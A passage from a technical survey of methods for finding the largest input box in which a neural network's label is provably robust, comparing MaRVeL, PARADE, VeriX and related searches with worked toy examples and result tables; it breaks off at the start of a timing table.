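Both rules make choices that the search cannot later undo. Izza and colleagues avoid this in their search for the largest box of a tree classifier. They start from the whole input domain, and for each counterexample they record a condition that at least one of the responsible sides must stop short of it. An optimiser then finds the largest box that meets all the conditions so far, and it may restrict different sides from those in the previous round. Every robust box meets all the conditions, so the first candidate to pass the verifier is the largest robust box. For random forests, the average number of rounds ranged from 2 to 141 across datasets, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially.

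The method depends on a tree classifier having a finite number of thresholds. Each counterexample rules out a whole cell between neighbouring thresholds, so the search eventually runs out of candidate boxes. In a neural network, a counterexample rules out only a single point, and the next candidate box can stop just short of that point and still contain its neighbours. Jha and Seshia note that a counterexample-guided loop may never end if there are infinitely many candidates.

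Even with a complete list of n counterexamples, finding the largest box that contains none of them would be hard. *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (2009) cites a proof that this problem is NP-hard when the number of dimensions is part of the input. *Faster Algorithms for Largest Empty Rectangles and Boxes* (2021) cites another hardness result, which suggests that the exponent of n in the running time has to grow with the number of dimensions. MaRVeL doesn't attempt to solve this problem. It stores only the positions of the frozen sides, which are at most 2d numbers, and keeps no list of counterexamples.

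### When the final box is maximal

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen sketch a proof that the search ends in a maximal box if it freezes a smallest hitting set after each failed proof, takes small steps, uses a precise verifier, and stops because every side is frozen.

Without the margin term, the size term moves every free side outwards at every step, so a side stops only at the domain limit or because MaRVeL froze it to exclude a counterexample. If the verifier is precise, the counterexample is real, and if the steps are small, it lies just beyond the frozen side. A smallest hitting set contains no unnecessary sides, so each frozen side is needed to exclude some counterexample. The margin term can hold a side back temporarily, but as λ₀ falls, the size term eventually outweighs it.

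MaRVeL gives up the first condition by using the union. The union is still a hitting set, so each failed proof freezes at least one side that really cannot move further, and after k failed proofs at least k sides are maximal. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call this bound very loose, because in practice several sides tend to reach a boundary together. It is certainly weak for images. If one failed proof freezes 500 sides of an MNIST box, the bound guarantees only that at least one of them is maximal.

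Small steps matter more for features that lower the margin slowly. If a search stops with 0.01 of margin left, the box could still have grown by 0.01 along a feature that lowers the margin at a rate of 1, or by a full unit along a feature that lowers it at a rate of 0.01. To come equally close to the maximum width in both features, the search would need much finer steps at the end.

The verifier is not precise for networks with more than 200 neurons in a layer, because it uses only partial MILPs for them. If it rejects a robust box, the network still gives the supposed counterexample the right label. Running the network on that point reveals the false alarm, so the point need not stop a side from growing. But the box remains unproven, and the search can end before its sides reach a boundary.

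Even an exact verifier is not enough if it returns only some of the weakest points. In the example with the flat right edge, suppose it returns only the corner (1.01, 0.32). The top side alone and the right side alone are then equally small hitting sets. If MaRVeL freezes the top at 0.3, the next proof still fails because of the right side, which then freezes too. The final box is not maximal, because the top could still move out to almost 1.01, and smaller steps would not help. The theorem avoids this by defining the weakest points as *all* points with the lowest margin. These include (1.01, 0), for which only the right side is responsible. However, a solver returns a finite number of points, so it cannot return every point on an edge.

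Rounding is a further problem because a maximal box ends where the worst-case margin is almost zero. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed the brightness of an image until the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, whose encoding MaRVeL also uses, could only just prove a box around it robust. They then found images in such boxes that the network misclassified when run. Requiring a small positive margin δ, as Liu and colleagues do, would absorb the solver's own rounding errors, but not every difference between the verified model and the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that these differences can be arbitrarily large if an attacker designs the network.

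Jia and Rinard also found that the solver often became extremely slow close to the threshold. MaRVeL is therefore most likely to reach its limit of 100 seconds per MILP near the end of a search, where maximality depends on precise answers.

The theorem's last condition is that the search ends with every side frozen. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that MaRVeL always terminates, because the box can't grow forever inside a bounded domain, there are only 2d sides to freeze, and λ₀ eventually falls below its minimum if growth stalls. But a search that stops because of the λ₀ minimum or the experiments' one-hour limit doesn't meet this condition. On a convolutional MNIST network, the average running time was 51.9 minutes, so many of those searches probably ran out of time before every side was frozen.

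Even if all four conditions hold, the box may not be the largest, because a frozen side can't move back in to make room for another side. In the toy classifier, once the right side freezes at 0.5, the sum of widths can't exceed 5.5, but the largest box has a sum of 6.

### A run in two dimensions

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's two-dimensional run starts at the input (0.075, 0.93). The box's top side reaches the domain limit of 1 at step 25 and stops growing.

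The first proof fails at step 89, with the counterexample (0.88, 0.649) in the lower right corner. The right and bottom sides are both responsible, and MaRVeL freezes them at 0.878 and 0.649, respectively. The bottom side's value matches the counterexample's second coordinate to three decimals, so the counterexample lay less than about 0.001 beyond that side. A smallest hitting set would have contained only one of these two sides.

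At step 90, the left side has moved out to 0.055 and the proof fails again, with a counterexample at (0.055, 0.649). Only the left side caused this failure, so MaRVeL freezes it at 0.065. No side is still free to grow, so MaRVeL returns the last proved box, [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1].

Two failed proofs guarantee that two sides are maximal, but here the left, right and bottom sides all reached a boundary. The union therefore lost no more than a fraction of a step. The average width is 0.582. The grid search's box is about 7% wider, but to reach it MaRVeL would have had to pull one side inwards so that another could move out, which was no longer possible after step 89.

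### How much width the freezing adds

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured the effect of freezing by comparing MaRVeL with a version that stops at the first failed proof. They used 12 networks, with 50 inputs for each and a limit of one hour per input. Freezing made the boxes 1.8 times as wide on average across the networks, but the factor varied greatly. These five networks span the range.

| Network | Width at first failed proof | Final width | Factor | Minutes, first failure and end |
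|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 0.093 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 12.4 and 32.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 neurons per layer | 0.147 | 0.191 | 1.3 | 10.2 and 47.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional layers | 0.032 | 0.063 | 2.0 | 4.2 and 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 neurons per layer | 0.015 | 0.047 | 3.1 | 0.7 and 21.3 |
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 0.010 | 0.041 | 4.1 | 2.7 and 51.9 |

The last two networks raise the average factor considerably, but the median is only about 1.3. In both of those networks, the first failure came within three minutes, when most sides may still have had plenty of room to grow. In the MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, the first failure came after 12 minutes, and the remaining 20 minutes increased the width by less than a tenth.

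The full search took 34 minutes on average, compared with 8 minutes up to the first failure, so the extra width might be due only to the extra time. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen therefore ran a version that continued after failed proofs but never froze a side because of them. It always used the full hour, and its boxes were about as wide as those of the version that stopped at the first failure.

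## How large the boxes are, and what accounts for the difference

Freezing sides made MaRVeL's boxes 1.8 times as wide on average. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also compared MaRVeL with the searches of Liu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, and its boxes were about five times as wide. The verifier accounts for much of that difference, and probably for nearly all of it on one network.

### The 2023 comparison

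The evaluation uses the same twelve networks, number of inputs and time limit as the freezing test. The networks have 100 to 4,368 neurons. Ten classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the other two distinguish malicious PDF files from harmless ones using 135 features. The score is the average box width.

Liu and colleagues' program accepts only fully connected networks, so the comparison with earlier methods covers only seven of the twelve networks. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen themselves extended that program to asymmetric boxes, which have separate left and right distances. Their results for Li and colleagues' method therefore show what such boxes achieve with Liu and colleagues' verifier.

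They also used binary search to find the largest uniform box provable with each verifier. In the table, the number after each dataset name is the neuron count in each of the two hidden layers.

| Network | Uniform, relaxation | Liu et al. | Li et al. | Uniform, MILP | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, 50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| PDF malware, 100 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
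| MNIST, 50 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 0.024 | 0.0295 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.191 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 250 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

MaRVeL's boxes are the widest in every row, 2.6 to 7.5 times as wide as Liu and colleagues' boxes. On the five convolutional networks, their average widths range from 0.005 to 0.063, which is 1.2 to 5.9 times the uniform width from the same verifier.

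If 8-bit pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels are 0.0039 apart. The MNIST width of 0.196 then spans about 50 levels, while the width of 0.005 for the largest CIFAR-10 network spans little more than one. The uniform box that the relaxation proves for CIFAR-10 contains no 8-bit image except the original.

These figures don't show how close the boxes come to the largest possible ones. That is known only for the two-dimensional dataset, where a grid search can find the optimum. Across 100 inputs, MaRVeL reached 93% of the optimal average width, and the earlier methods reached at most 26%. A grid search is infeasible with 784 features, and MaRVeL may be much further from the optimum there.

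### How much comes from the verifier

Comparing uniform boxes roughly separates the effect of the verifier from the effect of the search, because uniform boxes involve no search over separate sides. If one verifier proves a wider uniform box than the other, the difference is due to the verifier alone. The rest of the difference between the methods comes from how much each gains over its own uniform box when the sides can vary separately.

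| Ratio of widths | MNIST, 50 | CIFAR-10, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| MaRVeL to Liu et al. | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Uniform MILP to uniform relaxation | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| MaRVeL to its uniform box | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Liu et al. to their uniform box | 1.08 | 3.5 |

On the MNIST network, the better verifier accounts for a factor of 3.0 in the difference. Free sides account for another factor of 2.5, because they improve MaRVeL's result by a factor of 2.7 and Liu and colleagues' by a factor of 1.08. Together, these make a 7.5-fold difference.

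On the CIFAR-10 network, the verifier's factor is 7.5, more than the whole 6.7-fold difference, because free sides helped Liu and colleagues slightly more than they helped MaRVeL. The figure of 0.002 has only one significant digit, so the verifier's factor could be anywhere from 5.8 to 10, but even 5.8 would account for most of the difference. This MILP verifier isn't exact, since only 200 of the 400 neurons per layer get a switch, so an exact one might prove an even wider uniform box.

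For all seven networks, the uniform box from the MILP verifier is at least 1.7 times as wide as the non-uniform boxes from either earlier method. A plain binary search with the MILP verifier would therefore have produced wider boxes than either earlier method did.

In another experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen kept MaRVeL's search fixed and changed only the verifier. On the MNIST network with 50 neurons per layer, they gave switches to 10, 20, 30, 40 or all 50 neurons in each layer. With more switches, the boxes were wider and the search took longer.

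The effects can't be fully separated, because the benefit of free sides depends on the verifier. On the toy box [−0.5, 0.5] × [−1, 1], the parallel-line relaxation gives a lower bound of exactly 0 on the margin. Moving the left side out to −2 leaves the true worst-case margin at 0.5, but it widens the range of both neurons, which raises their upper lines and lowers the proved bound to −0.33. Widening a box can therefore lower the proved bound even in directions where it doesn't lower the true margin. This may be why asymmetric boxes gained so little over symmetric ones in the comparison, and part of the remaining factor of 2.5 on MNIST may also be due to the verifier.

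The verifier's factor also depends on the box. In the toy classifier, an exact verifier makes the uniform box 1.5 times as wide, but the non-uniform box (0.5, 1) can grow by only a third before the scores tie. To settle much of this question, one could multiply all the half-widths of Liu and colleagues' finished boxes by a common factor and find the largest factor that the MILP verifier accepts. This would take only about ten more proofs per input, but the 2023 comparison doesn't include it.

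### Radius or full width

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call the figure for uniform boxes a diameter, but it could be the radius ε instead of the full width 2ε, because they define a uniform box by the change ε it allows in each direction and start their binary search from ε = 0.1.

Whether the uniform figures are radii or widths doesn't affect the split between verifier and search, because doubling both figures leaves the ratio between them unchanged. It does affect the gain from free sides. If the figures are radii, MaRVeL's gain over the uniform box on the small MNIST network falls from 2.7 to 1.3. On a Fashion-MNIST network with three convolutional layers, MaRVeL's box would be narrower than the uniform box, with an average width of 0.011 compared with 0.018.

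Full width is the likelier reading. If the figures were radii, Liu and colleagues' boxes would be narrower on average than the uniform boxes of the same verifier on six of the seven networks. Their search maximises volume, and a box with at least the volume of a uniform box can't have a smaller average width, since the arithmetic mean of the widths is never below the geometric mean. (The argument fails if the averages leave out the part of an interval that lies beyond the darkest or brightest value, which would halve the width of every black pixel.)

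### The yardstick favours MaRVeL

Liu and colleagues maximise volume, as do Li and colleagues. MaRVeL maximises average width, which is also the measure used to compare all the boxes. This difference in objective can change the scores even when the methods use the same exact verifier. For the linear margin 2 − x₁ − 4x₂ from the second section, the box with the largest sum of widths has 1.6 times the average width of the box with the largest volume, although the wider box has zero volume.

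A simple model gives a rough size for the effect on MNIST. Suppose the margin is linear and the boxes are symmetric. Half the pixels have weight 1 and the other half a smaller weight w. The box with the highest volume is then

(1 + w)² / (4w)

times as wide on average as the uniform box. Liu and colleagues' gain of 1.08 corresponds to w ≈ 0.57. Maximising the sum of widths instead would give the whole margin to the less sensitive half and make the average 2/(1 + w) ≈ 1.28 times as wide again. In this model, the yardstick explains about 1.28 of the factor of 2.5. Real pixels differ in more than two steps and real margins bend, so the true share could well be larger.

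The same model gives 1.8 for CIFAR-10. MaRVeL's gain from free sides on that network was no clearer than that of Liu and colleagues, even on the measure that favors MaRVeL. This suggests that MaRVeL's search ended further from its own optimum there.

The ranking could even reverse if boxes were compared by the geometric mean of their widths. If half the pixels had a width of 0.391 and the other half 0.001, the average would be 0.196, as for MaRVeL on the small MNIST network, but the geometric mean would be only 0.020, less than the 0.024 of the relaxation's uniform box. There is no evidence that MaRVeL's boxes are this uneven. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged the width of each pixel over 50 images, and on the four networks they show, MaRVeL's average was larger than the earlier methods' for every pixel. Individual boxes could still have pixels that are almost fixed, which an average over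 images would not reveal. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen do not report geometric means.

Other kinds of robustness proof raise the same problem. For guarantees based on adding random noise to the input, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) calls for measuring the whole region as well as the usual radius when the noise differs between features.

A fair test would run each search with both objectives, give all methods the same time, and use the same verifier to determine when each box must stop growing. It would report the average and geometric mean of every box's widths, and state whether widths beyond the domain limits count. The test would first require adding the volume objective to MaRVeL.

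### Half an hour per input

MaRVeL averaged 34 minutes per input, so running all 600 inputs one after another would take about two weeks. On the seven fully connected networks, it took 19.9 times as long as the earlier methods, which averaged one to two minutes. That figure is a ratio of averages, and the ratio varies widely between networks. Compared with Liu and colleagues' search, MaRVeL took 8 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 380 times as long on the smaller malware network.

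Stopping at the first failed proof reduces the factor from 19.9 to 6.5, but the boxes are still 3.8 times as wide as those of Liu and colleagues.

Techniques from the verifiers of 2025 and 2026 might reduce the time spent on the MILPs by reusing information from earlier proofs, sharing whole parts of proofs, or solving each problem faster.

### Reusing what earlier proofs have learned

Elsaleh and colleagues speed up their binary search over ε by reusing *conflicts*, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons for which the verifier has ruled out a counterexample. They prove that a conflict remains valid for any box inside the one where the verifier found it, but it may be wrong for a larger box. In the toy box with a = b = 0.9, no counterexample has both neurons active, because the margin when both are active is 2 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2. With a = b = 1.1, the point (1.1,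 0) is a counterexample with both neurons active, because its margin is −0.2.

MaRVeL could reuse conflicts only when it moves from a failed candidate to a later box inside it, but it mostly moves from a proved box to a larger one. A search that starts with too large a box and shrinks it could reuse conflicts at every step.

The measured speedup from reuse depends on the order of the boxes. In the search for the largest uniform box, where ε goes up and down, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. In another task, the verifier splits a difficult box into halves, so every new box lies inside an earlier one. The speedup there was 1.92. Even a speedup of 1.92 would leave MaRVeL about ten times as slow as the earlier methods.

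### Sharing proofs

A verifier can also reuse work by storing a *template*, a set of intervals for the neurons of some middle layer, together with a proof that the rest of the network gives the right label for all values in those intervals. If a new box produces only values inside the template at that layer, the stored proof covers the remaining layers and the verifier can skip them. The verifier can widen the template as far as the proof allows, so a slightly larger input box might still fit.

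Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when proof sharing works. Every neuron that is unstable in a query must also be unstable in the template that covers the query. If different queries make different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has so many unstable neurons that its proof fails. With templates at fixed layers, the results ranged from a 1.91-fold speedup to a 14% slowdown. Their program, FastCert, tests a sample of 200 queries, then chooses the layers or does without templates. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed rule on average.

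The queries that Das and colleagues test change a few pixels of one image by any amount, so the results for growing boxes could differ. The larger obstacle is that they study only incomplete verifiers. In MaRVeL, templates might speed up the DeepPoly step, but that step takes little of the running time. A template match would also provide no weakest point to guide the search.

### Cutting away the part already proved

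*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each individual proof. A relaxation that fails on a whole box often still proves the label for part of it. The method cuts away as much of that part as it can while still leaving a box, and tightens the neurons' bounds on what is left.

The toy box with a = b = 0.8 needs just one cut. Its true worst-case margin is 0.4, but the linear relaxation proves only −0.4. The underlying linear bound is

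m ≥ 2 − (x₁ + 1.6) = 0.4 − x₁,

which is positive wherever x₁ < 0.4. Only [0.4, 0.8] × [−0.8, 0.8] remains. There, both weighted sums lie between −0.4 and 1.6, so the upper line of each neuron becomes 0.8y + 0.32. The two lines add up to 1.6x₁ + 0.64, which is at most 1.92, and the margin is at least 0.08. The proof succeeds without splitting a single neuron.

In branch and bound, fixing a neuron as on or off also gives a linear condition on the input, and Zhou and colleagues use these conditions in the same way. On one benchmark, this cut the number of subproblems by 96%, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another, the more thorough version of clipping halved the subproblems but took longer overall. Out of 200 queries on each dataset, clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. Both are image datasets with many more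 classes than CIFAR-10. Successful proofs took less than ten seconds on average.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up branch and bound by fixing several neurons at once and skipping the intermediate subproblems that would probably fail anyway. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

Clipping is part of α,β-CROWN, which handles non-uniform boxes as easily as uniform ones. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. A search like MaRVeL's could therefore use it in place of the MILP solver, and this is probably the most promising change, given how much of the 2023 result came from the verifier. But the search would need a new source of directions, because branch and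 bound stops once every subproblem has a positive bound, and it may not have found a weakest point by then. The search could instead run a gradient attack inside each proved box to find a point with a low margin. A poor point would only make the final box narrower, since the verifier still checks every box.

The last part of the search would remain slow, because verifiers take longer when a box is close to a class boundary, and a maximal box has almost no distance left on any side that stops at one. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses networks built so that the right answer is known and places the box at a chosen distance from a known point on the class boundary. α,β-CROWN proves many of these boxes but begins to run out of time as the distance shrinks or the number of features grows. NeuralSAT and PyRAT run out of time on more of the boxes.

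A short search of the literature up to December 2026 found no later system that reports the sizes of such boxes on larger networks. In the nearest work, *LEVIS* (2024) looks for the largest input regions with verifiable outputs, but uses balls instead of boxes. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) constructs maximal boxes, but uses them to estimate how often a classifier keeps its label after noise is added to its input to protect privacy.

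## Shrinking a box that is too large, and growing one feature at a time

MaRVeL starts at the input and moves all sides at once along a joint gradient. A search can also start from a box that is too large and cut it down until a proof succeeds, or it can widen the box along one feature as far as possible before moving to the next. Neither approach needs a derivative of the verifier, but both make early decisions that later steps can't reverse.

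### Cutting a box along a linear bound

Dimitrov and colleagues use a program called PARADE to find boxes in which the network gives every image the same wrong label. The search problem is the same as before, except that the wrong label replaces the correct one. The margin is the wrong label's score minus the highest other score, and a box is robust if this margin is positive throughout.

The first box comes from an attack. PARADE runs the attack many times near a test image, collects the points that get the chosen wrong label, and fits the smallest box around them. This box may also contain points with other labels, so PARADE shrinks it in rounds:

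1. A verifier, DeepPoly in the case of pixel changes, computes a linear function of the features that never exceeds the margin in the current box.
2. If the lowest value of this function in the box is not negative, PARADE returns the box.
3. Otherwise the lowest value is some negative number −P. PARADE moves sides inwards until the lowest value is at least −cP, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and keeps the sum of widths as high as possible.
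4. The verifier computes a new linear function for the smaller box, and the next round begins.

With c = 0, the next box always has a proof, because the old function is never negative inside it. But that box is usually smaller than necessary, because the verifier computed the function for the larger box, where its lines fit the neurons less closely. A higher c removes less in each round, so the verifier can compute tighter functions as the box shrinks.

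Suppose the samples for the toy classifier give the starting box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Every point in this box has label A, except for ties on the right edge, but the linear relaxation only gives the bound m ≥ −x₁, whose lowest value there is −1. With c = 0, PARADE would move the right side to 0 and stop. With c = 0.65, it goes through these boxes.

| Round | Right side | Lowest value of the bound |
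|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.396 |
| 2 | 0.497 | −0.137 |
| 3 | 0.441 | −0.044 |
| 4 | 0.422 | −0.013 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.013 |

In the last round, cP falls below a threshold, here 0.01, and PARADE sets it to zero to end the search. The final box has area 2.81, compared with 2 for c = 0. No value of c would move the right side past 0.414, where the relaxation gives exactly zero, although the true limit is 1.

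PARADE computes the relaxation only once per round and never differentiates it, so unlike Liu and colleagues' search, it also works with verifiers that provide no derivative. Dimitrov and colleagues rely on this for rotations and other geometric changes, where their verifier, DeepG, is not differentiable.

The loop may shrink the box until it no longer contains the particular input a user cares about. Suppose samples from the whole domain of the toy classifier give the starting box [−2, 1] × [−2, 2], which is the smallest box around all points with label A. With c = 0.65, the right side moves to 0.07, then to −0.33, and ends at −0.44, so the input (0, 0) drops out in the second round. An extra constraint could keep an input inside, but it can't be met in the second round here, because the linear function contains only x₁ and no box containing x₁ = 0 meets the condition.

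### Sum of widths for pixels, volume for rotations

The cut in step 3 is a linear program. Only one side of the box per feature affects the lowest value of the verifier's function, and moving that side inwards by one unit raises this value by the size of the function's slope in that feature. The move also removes one unit of width, whichever feature is cut. The program therefore narrows the box in the feature with the steepest slope first, to zero width if necessary, before narrowing it in the next steepest.

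This is why a few pixels in PARADE's boxes end up with a single permitted value. A few fixed pixels among thousands do little harm, but geometric changes have only three or four parameters, and fixing one could mean that the guarantee allows no rotation at all. Suppose rotation and scaling each have a range of length 1, the slopes are 4 for rotation and 2 for scaling, and the bound has to rise by 4. Maximizing the sum of widths keeps the full range for scaling and leaves none for rotation, while maximizing the volume leaves widths of 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for scaling.

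Maximising the logarithm of the volume is no longer a linear program, so PARADE uses gradient descent from several starting points and keeps the best result. This is practical because there are so few parameters.

### How large PARADE's boxes are

The simplest way to shrink a box is to move all sides inwards by the same amount and find that amount by binary search. Dimitrov and colleagues used this as their baseline. They report the median number of images per box. The last two columns show this as the geometric mean of the number of brightness values per pixel or colour channel.

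| Network | Images, uniform shrinking | Images, PARADE | Values, uniform | Values, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 neurons | 10²⁴ | 10¹²¹ | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 10³³⁹ | 10⁴⁹⁴ | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 10⁹ | 10¹³⁷ | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 10³⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁸⁶ | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 10³⁸⁰ | 10⁵⁷³ | 1.33 | 1.54 |

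Although the exponents are very large, a typical pixel has fewer than two permitted values on four of the five networks. Still, PARADE produced a box with more than 1,000 images in 193 of 194 cases, while uniform shrinking did so in 141. The largest network has about 62,000 neurons, far more than any in MaRVeL's evaluation, and computing a box for it took about two minutes.

Geometric changes take longer, with average times between 6 and 25 minutes across nine combinations of network and transformation. PARADE succeeded in 356 of 392 cases. The baseline here, which splits each parameter's range into equal parts and verifies each part without shrinking it, succeeded in 33 cases with about as much time or more. For small rotations, scalings and shears of CIFAR-10 images, the median region contains at least 10⁵⁹⁹ images.

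Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted Liu and colleagues' method to the same task and gave it and PARADE the same starting boxes and about 200 seconds. On a fully connected MNIST network, PARADE produced all 84 boxes, with a median of 10¹⁸⁴ images, and the adapted method produced 76, with a median of 10⁴⁶. These medians correspond to about 1.7 and 1.1 values per pixel. Some of this difference may come from the verifier, since the slope of DeepPoly's lower lines can be adjusted, while Liu and colleagues' lower lines must be parallel to the upper ones.

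Starting from a box that is too large works less well on larger networks. On two of the MNIST networks, the verifier's bound on the first box was below −1,000, and the loop did not converge. Dimitrov and colleagues had to shrink those boxes uniformly until the bound was above −100 before they could use PARADE. This problem would probably be more common in a search for large boxes with the correct label, because correctly classified points fill most of the space near an image. A box around them would be larger than a box around the results of an attack, so the relaxation would be looser.

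### Widening one feature after another

The other strategy starts from the input and finishes with one feature before going on to the next. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* uses it to explain decisions, in two stages. The first stage looks for a small set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. It starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, letting each range over its entire domain. If the label provably stays the same, the feature stays free. Otherwise, it goes back to its original value. The second stage gives each feature that is still fixed an interval. It moves the upper end outwards in small steps until a proof fails, goes back one step, and then does the same with the lower end.

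One example in the paper is a formula for a student's grade. The final score is the higher of the mark for an optional project and a weighted sum of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score from 7 up to but not including 9 gives a B. A student has 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which makes a score of 8. With the quiz and project marks fixed, the weighted sum can't exceed 8.5 and the project keeps the score at 8 or more, so the exam and homework marks can take any value from 0 to 10. The second stage widens the range for the quiz mark. It can rise to 6.6, where the weighted sum is at most 8.98, but the next step, 6.8, would allow an A. It can fall to 0 because the project mark alone secures the B. Finally, the project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The result is a box over all four marks, and each step is proved.

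The order of the two intervals doesn't matter in this example, because the quiz and the project enter the score separately. In the toy classifier, the features share one margin, so the order matters, as it did for symmetric boxes. If x₁ is expanded first, its right side moves out to 1 and its left side to −2, and x₂ can then only reach 1 in either direction. If x₂ is expanded first, its interval covers its whole domain, and x₁ can't move to the right at all. Up to ties, the results are as follows.

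| Order | Final box | Area | Sum of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | [−2, 1] × [−1, 1] | 6 | 5 |
| x₂, then x₁ | [−2, 0] × [−2, 2] | 8 | 6 |

These are the two extremes of the toy classifier's family of maximal boxes, and a search that completes one feature at a time never reaches the boxes between them. Here one of the extremes happens to be the largest box. With a linear margin and no domain limits, extending the first feature would use up the entire margin, leaving the other features no room to move in the directions that reduce it.

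*Delivering Inflated Explanations* tested the method on random forests for 38 datasets with 4 to 64 features. Computing an explanation took 7 seconds on average and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. The second stage is easy for tree classifiers because they have a finite list of thresholds.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, applied the same idea to a neural network with 50 neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. The first stage released 38% of the features with 13 calls to the verifier. After the second stage, 79% could vary at least somewhat, and the two stages together had taken 40 calls and half a second. Labbaf and colleagues limited the number of attempts per interval, so the search may have stopped early on some sides. At three calls per feature, an MNIST image would need about 2,400 calls,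 each on a much harder problem.

### Free or fixed

Most work on neural networks avoids these calls by skipping the second stage. It sets one ε in advance and gives each feature a half-width of either ε or 0, which needs only one proof per feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes limiting features to ±ε as more feasible than releasing them over their entire domain. The features that stay fixed are the *verified explanation* of the label.

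*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) introduced a widely used version for images. It first ranks the pixels by how much the predicted class's score falls when a single pixel changes to zero or to its opposite brightness. It then tries to free the pixels one by one, from least to most sensitive. Each failed proof also provides a counterexample, which shows how changing the pixel being tested, together with those already freed, can change the label.

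This order makes sense for a linear margin because releasing feature i uses up |wᵢ|ε of the margin, whatever the other features do. Starting with the smallest |wᵢ| therefore releases the most features. On MNIST with ε = 0.05, Wu and colleagues compared the ranking with random orders and also compared their complete verifier, Marabou, with DeepPoly. The average width in the table is calculated from the number of free pixels and ignores the minimum and maximum pixel values.

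| Verifier and order | Fixed pixels | Average width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, by sensitivity | 181 | 0.077 | 175 |
| Marabou, random | 294 | 0.062 | 157 |
| DeepPoly, by sensitivity | 331 | 0.058 | 106 |
| DeepPoly, random | 467 | 0.040 | 100 |

With Marabou as the verifier, a good feature order increases the average width by about a quarter. Replacing DeepPoly with Marabou increases the width by a third if the order is good, so the verifier matters at least as much as the order, as it did in the comparison of MaRVeL with earlier methods.

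No single ranking is right for every network, because the margin used up by releasing one feature can depend on which others are already free. In the toy classifier, releasing x₂ by ±0.9 uses up 0.9 of the margin if x₁ is fixed, and none if x₁ already has a range of ±0.9. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harder such interactions make the problem. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, finding the smallest possible set of fixed features takes a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features. If each function can depend on a small, constant number of features, the worst case requires exponentially many calls under standard assumptions, as it does for general networks. Releasing features one at a time avoids the exponential number of calls and returns a set with no feature that could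 still be released, but Refaeli and colleagues note that the set can depend strongly on the order.

Such a box is rarely maximal in the ordinary sense. With ε = 1.2, the search on the toy classifier fixes x₁ at 0 and releases x₂. The resulting box, {0} × [−1.2, 1.2], has zero area, although the x₁ interval could extend from −2 to almost 0.8.

Wu and colleagues also repeat the search for many values of ε and colour each pixel by the largest ε at which it is free. Each colour comes from a separate proof, so the map as a whole doesn't prove that one large box is robust. In the toy classifier, x₂ is free at ε = 1.9, and both features are free at ε = 0.9. But the box with half-widths 0.9 for x₁ and 1.9 for x₂ is not robust, because the half-widths add up to 2.8.

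### Faster explanations and larger networks

Many neighbouring pixels in the ranking are free, so testing them one by one wastes verifier calls. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that releases a whole group at once and halves the group if the proof fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) makes three further changes in its program, FaVeX. After the first failure on a single pixel, FaVeX goes back to testing pixels individually, because long runs of free pixels are unlikely from then on. It starts each proof by dividing the problem the same way the previous proof did. To look for counterexamples, it takes the point that came closest to another label in the previous test and changes only the newly released pixels.

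These are the average times in seconds per image, all with the same verifier.

| Dataset and number of ReLUs | One by one | Groups | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
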